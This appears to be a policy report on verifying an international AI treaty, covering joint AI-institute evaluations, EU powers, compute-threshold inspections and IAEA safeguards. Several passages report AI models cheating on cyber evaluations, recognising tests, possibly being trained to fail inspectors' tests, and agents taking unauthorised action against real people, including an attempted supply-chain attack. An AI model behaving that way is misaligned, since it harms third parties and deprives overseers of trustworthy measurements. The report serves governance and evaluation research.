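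*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in languages such as Telugu, Kiswahili and Cantonese. In most cases they worked slightly less well, with results within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) was the weakest. Each institute had people check the models' answers in its own languages. Some answers opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions, which makes them hard for an automated judge to classify.

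The third exercise moved on to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger of the two models behaved safely in about 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks on average across languages, and the smaller one in about 23%. Each language had 156 tasks, each run once, so the 95% margin of error around a score near 50% is about eight percentage points. The AI judges disagreed with the human judges in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The human judges also sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A treaty would have to settle such points in its definitions, since better measurement would not resolve them.

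The British, Australian and EU testers ran the cyber tasks, while the Kenyan, Canadian and Korean institutes helped analyse the results. Each team changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions did not significantly change the success rate, but the choice of benchmark changed it a lot. On one set of 79 tasks, the two models had inconsistent results on 49% and 57% of the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so a single run could have made either model look much better or worse than it was.

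The Americans took part only in the pilot, although the cyber testers used a version of a benchmark that CAISI had built. Their closest cooperation has been with the UK. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share access to them. They published pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, according to the AI Security Institute's publications list. They were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The 2024 tests resemble an inspectorate's work more than the Network's exercises do, because the models had not yet been released when they were tested. But the tests involved only two governments, both on good terms with the developers.

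### What a test result can establish

A success is usually more informative than a failure. If an agent breaks into a simulated network without help, the testers know that it can do so under those conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers did not bring it out. Seah and colleagues found that faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40% of the cyber tasks that the models failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that present methods cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities.

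The amount of computing a tester pays for also affects the results, and more so as models improve. In the 2025 exercise, doubling the text an agent could process on each task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes, but the testers warned that this might not hold for stronger models. By July 2026 AISI had found that raising this kind of limit changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a treaty fixed the test budget along with the threshold, increasingly capable models would pass as the budget became too small to reveal what they could do.

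A model can also appear safe because it lacks skill. In the third exercise, the smaller model did better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian testers thought it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

Some errors inflate the score instead. A model may look up the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. The institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can cut off the model's internet access and search the transcripts for signs of cheating, though a model that cheats cleverly has still shown some skill.

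A harder problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Agents in the third exercise sometimes remarked that they were in a simulation while carrying out a harmful task. In an experiment that AISI published in April 2026, an agent inside an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of the human operators and some of the institute's research history. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any such awareness a model expresses, but accepts that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. How to measure this is an open research question. The problem matters more under a treaty than in voluntary testing, because a developer that wanted to pass could train its model to do badly on tasks that look like the inspectors' tests.

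AISI said in a 2024 article that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe because the science is "too nascent". The article is still on its website, and nothing in its 2026 findings on cheating and test budgets suggests that it has changed its view. This is a reason for a treaty to use a rule that inspectors can apply without certifying any model as safe. For instance, parties might agree that a model needs specified protections if it completes a specified simulated attack. Inspectors would then only have to report whether the model had completed the attack.

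A state accused on the basis of a test would want to repeat the test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, says the Network's members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but left open how much to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, says the Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible, while AISI's summary of the same post mentions exceptions for weapons-related test data and methods of breaking safeguards. Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which spoils the test. An international body could perhaps let the accused state's experts examine the test in a secure room, as long as somebody then replaced the questions.

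Testing has risks of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which works through software that others rely on. Britain's AI minister told Parliament of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AISI has since changed the security of its test environment and says that work remains. A treaty laboratory that ran dangerous models for many states would need at least that level of containment, and rules on who pays for any damage.

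### Access by consent

AISI wants access to more than the public version of a model so that it can test the model properly. In 2024 it asked for a "helpful only" version, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. It also asked for regular discussions with the developer's own testers, enough time before release, and guarantees that the developer would not log the tests, because a developer that had the questions could prepare its next model for them.

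The institute cannot insist on any of this. It is not a regulator, and decisions about release stay with the developers, as the trade association techUK (2024) noted when the institute first set out its approach. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still credits the institute with using voluntary access to find dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

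The institutes' access can easily stop. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. The UK had no law to invoke against the companies and no agreement that obliged the United States not to interfere, even though both countries belong to the Network. Under a treaty, a state would have to promise to make its companies cooperate and not to obstruct the testers itself.

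British members of Parliament have drawn a similar conclusion about domestic law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and stop their release. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Alongside the report, it asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027.

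The government has proposed a narrower power in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads a new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what appears to be the same amendment, tabled on 19 October, as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. As described there, the power would be most useful after an incident, and its details would depend on later regulations. The government's commitments on the bill also limit international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners. If that limit covers test results, it would exclude four of the Network's ten members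 (Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the Republic of Korea).

Smaller institutes have less access to lose. In June 2026 Singapore's media and technology regulator signed a memorandum with Microsoft to explore ways to get access to frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). Singapore, a Network member, had led or helped to lead all three joint exercises but was still seeking access to these models.

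In the United States, CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. The executive order of June 2026 did not change that, but three proposals in Congress would. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them as of 4 December, when none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create the regulator without binding federal safety standards.

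A law of this kind would matter more to a treaty than any British one, because so many of the leading developers are American. It would let the United States keep a promise that its companies will submit to testing, but it would not give foreign or international inspectors any right to be present.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act already contains compulsory powers. It has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The office also represents the EU in the Network and was one of the three members that ran the cyber tests in 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

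The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

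These powers show that a public tester can have a legal right to examine a foreign company's model if the company wants to sell in a large enough market. But the Act generally applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It could therefore miss a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own use, or one built for an army, which are models a treaty between rivals would most need to cover.

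The Act protects trade secrets and lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under suitable confidentiality arrangements. A treaty could supply such an arrangement. Without one, the AI Office could know that a model was dangerous but be unable to show the evidence to most of the Network.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. This would let evaluators examine how a company trains, secures and uses its models internally, which a test of the finished product cannot show. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded on 18 September with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

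- the same access to systems, data, staff and premises as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data
- full editorial control for the evaluators, who should not have significant other business with the company or accept payment that depends on their findings
- direct communication with the company's board, and publication subject only to redactions that are limited in time and protect intellectual property, security, privacy or public safety
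- protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if the findings are unwelcome

The companies' first arrangements meet some of these conditions. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI described agreements with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

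Under a treaty, it would be harder to agree on what companies may redact. A company has good reasons to keep its training methods out of a public report, but it could also redact evidence of a breach. An international body could give a full confidential version to the states that have to judge compliance and publish a shorter one. Companies would then have to trust every government on the council with their secrets, including the governments of their competitors' home countries.

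The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from the company they examine, which is sensible when only the company has an interest in the result. A treaty inspector would also need similar protection from governments, including the one that issues the inspector's visa and the one that hopes to rehire the inspector afterwards. Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's consent, which it can withdraw without breaking an international obligation.

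## Checking compliance with an AI treaty: the example of a limit on training compute

Suppose the parties to a treaty agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP unless international inspectors supervise the training. To verify compliance, inspectors would mostly have to find chips, count them and check what they were used for. Even an evaluator who worked inside an AI company and had full access to its models could not confirm that the company's home state was keeping the treaty, because tests measure what a finished model can do, not how many operations went into training it. The evaluator also couldn't test a model that the developer had kept secret.

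### How long a forbidden training run takes

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give a simple way to estimate training compute. Multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format, and utilisation is typically between 20% and 60%. At 40%, reaching the limit takes

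10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 days of work for a single chip. A developer would divide the work among many:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days |
| 5,000 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days |

These times are approximate. With 10,000 chips, the run takes 58 days at 20% utilisation and 19 days at 60%. Switching to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the peak speed and so halves the time.

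Inspectors could check the hardware estimate against the model's design, since training compute is about six times the number of active parameters (weights) multiplied by the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. But when outsiders have to guess some of the figures, the hardware and design estimates can differ by as much as a factor of two. A treaty would need to allow for this error, perhaps by requiring developers to report even runs that are well below the limit.

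The treaty would also have to define which computing counts toward the limit. Erben and colleagues see a case for leaving out the computing used to generate artificial training data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission includes it. Without a shared definition, two parties could honestly report different totals for the same model.

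According to the table, a state with 100,000 chips in one place could exceed the limit between two monthly inspections, so inspectors would need a lasting record of what the chips had done. A state with 5,000 chips would need two months, but it could use a building that is much harder to find.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

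- Developers really did the work they declared.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters (groups of linked chips) did no other large-scale work.
- No large cluster is missing from the declarations.

Capability evaluations are relevant only to the second claim. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that this check would detect the violation. Better evaluations would not help if the state could hide a computing cluster. The state could also combine small violations, doing half of a forbidden training run at a hidden site and the other half in unreported time at a declared one. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by setting the trigger for each check at half the treaty's limit.

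### Following the chips from the factory

Inspectors would start with a register of AI chips' owners and locations. New chips are easier to register than existing ones because, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*, few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip and follow it to a declared data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives this concentration as one reason to base verification on computing power.

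Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, but it identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. One per cent of those would be enough for the 29-day run in the table.

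A developer might also rent chips rather than buy them. The UN board warns that developers could avoid checks that rely on tracing hardware by renting in another jurisdiction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares splitting a training run among several cloud companies to splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. Cloud companies already keep billing and performance data that would reveal many large runs. Erben and colleagues note that the EU would struggle to demand this data by itself, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A treaty could require each party to collect the data from cloud companies in its territory.

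Governments could practise verification on the chip export controls they already enforce, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends. It rates on-site inspection as established and remote video inspection as relatively established. A more unusual idea is to ask buyers at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which would be hard for a buyer who had smuggled them elsewhere.

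### Looking for hidden clusters

Large clusters give off a lot of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

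Koopmanschap and Barten therefore estimate that the smallest detectable data centre has about 10,000 chips, provided nobody is trying to hide it. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more cautious: they think searching for secret data centres may work above about 50,000 chips, but would not let a treaty depend on it. Their assumption is safer for a treaty between rivals, because a state that broke the rule would also try to hide the evidence.

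Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories do too. The state under inspection also controls the records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests getting grid data through espionage or separate measuring devices, and tracking important components through customs records.

A state determined to hide a data center might build it underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could hold the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Few yards can make the pressure vessels, and other states can use tracking signals to follow the ships that lay power cables, so their best chance of noticing the site would be during construction. Underground sites are easier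 to maintain and to disguise as mines or civil works.

Hidden clusters will matter more as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the estimate MIRI's draft treaty relies on, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. A thousand chips could then train it in 32 days, in a building indistinguishable from an ordinary one in satellite images. Lowering the treaty's limit would keep the rule relevant but would not make the building easier to find.

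### Random visits to declared sites

Inspectors who cannot visit every declared data centre can choose some at random. If there are N sites, k of them are breaking the rule and inspectors visit n, the chance of visiting at least one violator is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit misses.

If inspectors visit ten of 50 sites at random and one site is in violation, they have a 20% chance of visiting it. If five sites are in violation, the chance of visiting at least one is about 69%. To have a 90% chance of reaching a single violator, inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 50 sites. Four rounds of ten visits, with the sites redrawn from all 50 each time, would give them a 59% chance of reaching a single violator, as long as the violation or its traces lasted through all four rounds.

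A developer might spread a forbidden run over several declared sites to make each one look harmless, but using five sites instead of one raises the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them from 20% to 69%. This calculation does not cover sites that the state has left off its list.

The sample must be drawn fairly. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method for auditing private data that would also suit this purpose. The party under audit first commits to a complete list that it cannot later change. A public source of random numbers that neither side controls then determines the sample. Without these safeguards, a cheating party could secretly repeat the draw until the sample contained no violations. In one of the paper's examples, 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample size is 100. Making five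 secret draws instead of one raises the party's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 88%.

Inspectors who reach the right site could still miss undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists several ways to hide them inside a declared data centre. The operator could mix them in with declared chips, put them in secret rooms or in areas that supposedly hold none, or move them during the inspection. Inspectors could respond by checking serial numbers, installing their own cameras and watching the exits. Scher and Thiergart point to the START nuclear treaty as a precedent for continuous monitoring of the perimeter and exits. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors check the building's design during construction, as the IAEA does to look for hidden rooms and pipes.

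### Checking what the chips did

Counting chips accurately does not show how they are used. Training a model and answering users' questions both consist of basic arithmetic, and a chip looks the same from the outside while doing either.

Operators could keep a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model's weights saved during training. Inspectors would re-run short, randomly chosen segments and check whether the results matched. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adds a check for undeclared runs. Chips would log traces of the weights they were training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. A large run uses many chips, so a fairly small sample has a good chance of including one of them.

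Next, inspectors would add up all the work they had confirmed and compare it with what the cluster could have done in that time. The unconfirmed share has to be small. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation can do about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If inspectors confirmed 90% of that, the remaining 10²⁵ or so would still be enough for a forbidden run.

Even an honest operator's declaration can differ from the number of operations its chips performed, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips had performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would have to decide whether the extra operations were really repeats.

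The inspectors would also handle some of a country's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal for protecting these is a computing centre that both sides trust. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors provide and guard the computers, while the inspected state controls the outer room, the cables and what people carry out. The inspectors can run their checks, but only a small amount of information, such as a verdict on compliance, leaves the building.

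Limiting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, while a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer text questions efficiently. Inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow links between the groups, then check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. But the limits might slow permitted work on images and video, and developers could get around them with better methods of distributed training.

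Devices in or beside the chips could do more of this automatically. A chip's response times to servers around the world could confirm its rough location. The chip could also keep a protected log of its work, or stop running without a valid licence. These methods work only if the chip can withstand tampering by its owner, which may be a state with excellent engineers. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips can. They cite Intel's report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, and their figures imply that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices, such as network cable taps or power sensors, would avoid replacing the chips, but engineers still have to develop and test them.

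Experts disagree widely about how soon hardware of this kind could be ready. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars for the work up to production at scale, to a judgement that it is impossible.

### Whistleblowers, and what could start now

People who work on AI projects can reveal violations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A treaty could give these workers a safe way to report violations, offer them asylum and financial rewards, and let inspectors interview them in private. Regular meetings between inspectors and all relevant staff would make it harder for a state to single out those who talk.

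It is uncertain how well relying on whistleblowers would work. A government could confine a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Still, whistleblowers could expose any kind of violation, including tampering with the other checks.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long the main methods would take to develop. The table combines their ratings with the weaknesses described above.

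| Method | Main use | Feasibility and development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Tracing ownership and location | High, under 1 year | Chips sold before the treaty |
| Satellite images | Finding large undeclared sites | High, under 1 year | Small or disguised sites |
| Counting chips on site | Checking declarations | High, under 1 year | Needs intrusive access |
| Limits on links between chips | Preventing large training runs | High, under 1 year | Advances in distributed training |
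| Re-running recorded training | Confirming declared work | Medium, 1–5 years | Needs a computing centre both sides trust |
| Locating chips by response time | Tracking chips remotely | High, 2–4 years | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Devices that monitor or restrict chips | Checking or limiting use | Medium, 2–5 years | Tampering by a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Exposing any violation | High, under 1 year | Small, loyal teams |

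The ratings for development time assume strong political support and are little help in predicting whether a government would admit inspectors. The methods that are ready soonest generally need the most access to buildings and people. More advanced technology could reduce the intrusion, but governments that wanted an agreement quickly would have to accept inspectors in their data centres.

### Adding a rule about capabilities

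Suppose the parties then add a rule that no one may develop a model able to complete a specified simulated cyberattack without human help. A capability evaluation would then provide evidence about compliance. If the model completes the attack, its developer has broken the rule, however little compute went into training. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence that the developer has complied, as with failure in any capability evaluation.

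Inspectors would first need to know that the model they tested was the one released to users. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and a dishonest developer could submit a weaker one. A hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, would reveal the difference. The computer running the test calculates a hash from the model's weights and code, and its chip signs the hash with a secret key. Inspectors later request the hash from the machines that serve the model to users, and if the two match, the model is the same.

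Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the hashes would no longer match after even a harmless update. The developer could keep a protected log of every change to show that the new version differs only slightly, though inspectors might still want to retest the model.

Inspectors can trust the hash only if they can trust the machine that produces it, so the calculation should take place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware designed to keep even its owner from reading or altering what runs inside. This would also let the developer hide the weights from the inspectors, and the inspectors hide their questions from the developer. In late 2024 Nvidia's version worked only on one H100 at a time and did not protect against advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart expected that developing a reliable way to match models would take one to four years. Until then,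 inspectors could watch the developer run the tests, or repeat some of them on the public version and compare the results.

A developer could train a model to fail the inspectors' tests, and a matching hash would not reveal this, because the copy in use would have the same weights and hidden ability. Inspectors could train the model further to recover the ability, or search the training record for signs that the developer had taught it to fail. Both methods require much more access than asking the model questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model.

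The capability rule also covers models that inspectors don't know about. It sets no minimum size, so a small model, or an old one with some extra training, could break it. Testing every declared model would therefore not rule out a violation. The parties could limit the rule to models above a compute threshold, but they would then need all the checks on chips described above.

Tests can help a little in checking how much compute a developer has declared. Performance tends to improve predictably with training compute, and Erben and colleagues suggest using test scores to estimate how much was really used. A model that scored far higher than expected from its declared compute might come from an unreported run or from a better algorithm, so inspectors would have reason to ask for the training record but not enough evidence to accuse the developer of a violation.

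### What the institutes can and cannot do

The institutes are best prepared for the testing that a capability rule would require. They know how to draw out a model's abilities, read transcripts for signs of cheating and find out why two laboratories got different scores. Britain's AISI has also tried confidential testing. According to Baker and colleagues, it took part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using the kind of protected hardware that a treaty body would need. Because the developer cooperated, the pilot did not show whether the hardware would withstand a hostile state.

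The EU's AI Office has some of the powers needed for a system of declarations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. The office can demand records that include the compute, training time and energy used. It could compare an estimate of compute based on the hardware with one based on the model's design, but Erben and colleagues caution that a consistent set of false figures would pass. Someone would need access to the machines to detect such a fraud.

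No institute has shown that it can trace chips, search for data centres, inspect them or check hardware for tampering. The Network's joint exercises and best-practice document deal with testing models and do not cover these tasks. Much of the expertise is in export-control offices, intelligence agencies and hardware-security laboratories. The Network would have to recruit from them or leave these tasks to another body.

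Baker and colleagues suggest that the institutes could fund research on verification and join pilot projects. Two friendly members could run the first pilot together. One would train a small model and keep a record of the training with a few deliberate falsehoods in it, and the other would try to find them.

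## IAEA safeguards agreements and the Additional Protocol

An inspector needs a legal right to enter a data centre and count its chips. IAEA inspectors have had the right to enter nuclear plants for more than fifty years. Creating that right took several layers of law, and states have still found ways to withhold access.

### The right to enter a nuclear plant

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, allows it to apply safeguards, which are checks that keep nuclear material in peaceful use. A state's obligation to accept safeguards comes from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, rather than from joining the agency. The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* quotes this article in its preamble. The obligation applies only to parties without nuclear weapons, which excludes the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States,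 Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom).

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out what each safeguards agreement must contain. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, which is why lawyers call the agreement "comprehensive". The agreement stays in force as long as the state is party to the NPT. Technical details, such as where inspectors may take measurements in a plant, go into Subsidiary Arrangements, which the agency and the state can change without amending the agreement.

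Most states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, a state can adopt such a protocol only as a supplement to a safeguards agreement.

Domestic law must then allow access to private premises. The United States, which accepted a Protocol voluntarily, did this by statute. Under the U.S. Code, the IAEA must give separate notice each time it seeks access under the Protocol, and the visitors must show their credentials to the owner or occupant before they enter. The law also provides for warrants, excludes financial data from inspections unless the Protocol requires it, and preserves the government's right to limit access. A treaty that covered American AI companies would need a similar statute.

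### A safeguards year

The state must first report what nuclear material it has, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. It must also describe the design of each plant, and for a new plant it must do this before any nuclear material arrives. To account for the material, the agency divides plants into "material balance areas", each with points where operators measure all nuclear material that goes in or out.

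After that, the state reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of each month in which they occur. From time to time an operator takes a physical inventory, which means counting and measuring everything actually present. The accountants then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 300 kg of nuclear material, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg, so its books should show 330 kg. If a count finds 328 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The missing material may be stuck in the pipes, measured badly or stolen. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

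The agreement's aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. It does not define either term in numbers, but the agency's safeguards glossary does. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limits for detection depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components.

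| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which to detect diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months if in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months if in spent fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

These figures make large plants difficult to safeguard. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1% amounts to 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. Accounting alone can't show whether that much plutonium is missing, so the agency also uses seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits.

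Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, make their own measurements and take samples, which the agency sends to laboratories. They give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and generally a week's notice elsewhere. They may also make some routine visits, chosen at random, without notice. They may not operate the equipment, and the state's officials may accompany them as long as this causes no delay.

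States also put a yearly limit on inspections. The maximum for a reactor is 50 days of one inspector's presence. For a plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the maximum starts at 450 days and rises with the amount of material.

About once a year the agency assesses each state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare information from the state, the agency's own inspections, and other sources such as news reports and trade data. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the favourable conclusion is usually that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If a Protocol is also in force, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, including any the state might have failed to declare.

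### Named inspectors and commercial secrets

The IAEA needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends. Under INFCIRC/153, the Director General gives the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. The state can later withdraw its acceptance without giving a reason. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors. The Additional Protocol speeds up the process by treating a state's silence for three months as acceptance.

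The right to refuse inspectors protects a state against spies, but also lets it remove people who know its plants too well. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the IAEA's most experienced enrichment inspectors. AI inspectors would be particularly vulnerable to this because few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them come from the United States, Britain or China.

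INFCIRC/153 protects states' secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and may not share what it learns with any other state, except for specific information the Board needs. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors read them. It can also ask the agency to draw a special accounting boundary around a secret process, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without watching what happens inside.

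The Protocol adds managed access, which lets the state limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety or information useful for making weapons. For example, an operator might cover a control panel or choose the inspectors' route through a building. The restrictions must not prevent the checks the agency needs to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. If the operator won't show a room, it has to offer another way to check whether the room contains anything undeclared.

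These rules would suit data centres. A developer could keep its code and training records on site for inspectors to read, and inspectors could measure a cluster's power use and network traffic from outside a boundary. Model weights would need stronger protection than most nuclear designs, since anyone who stole them could use the model at once.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Protocol

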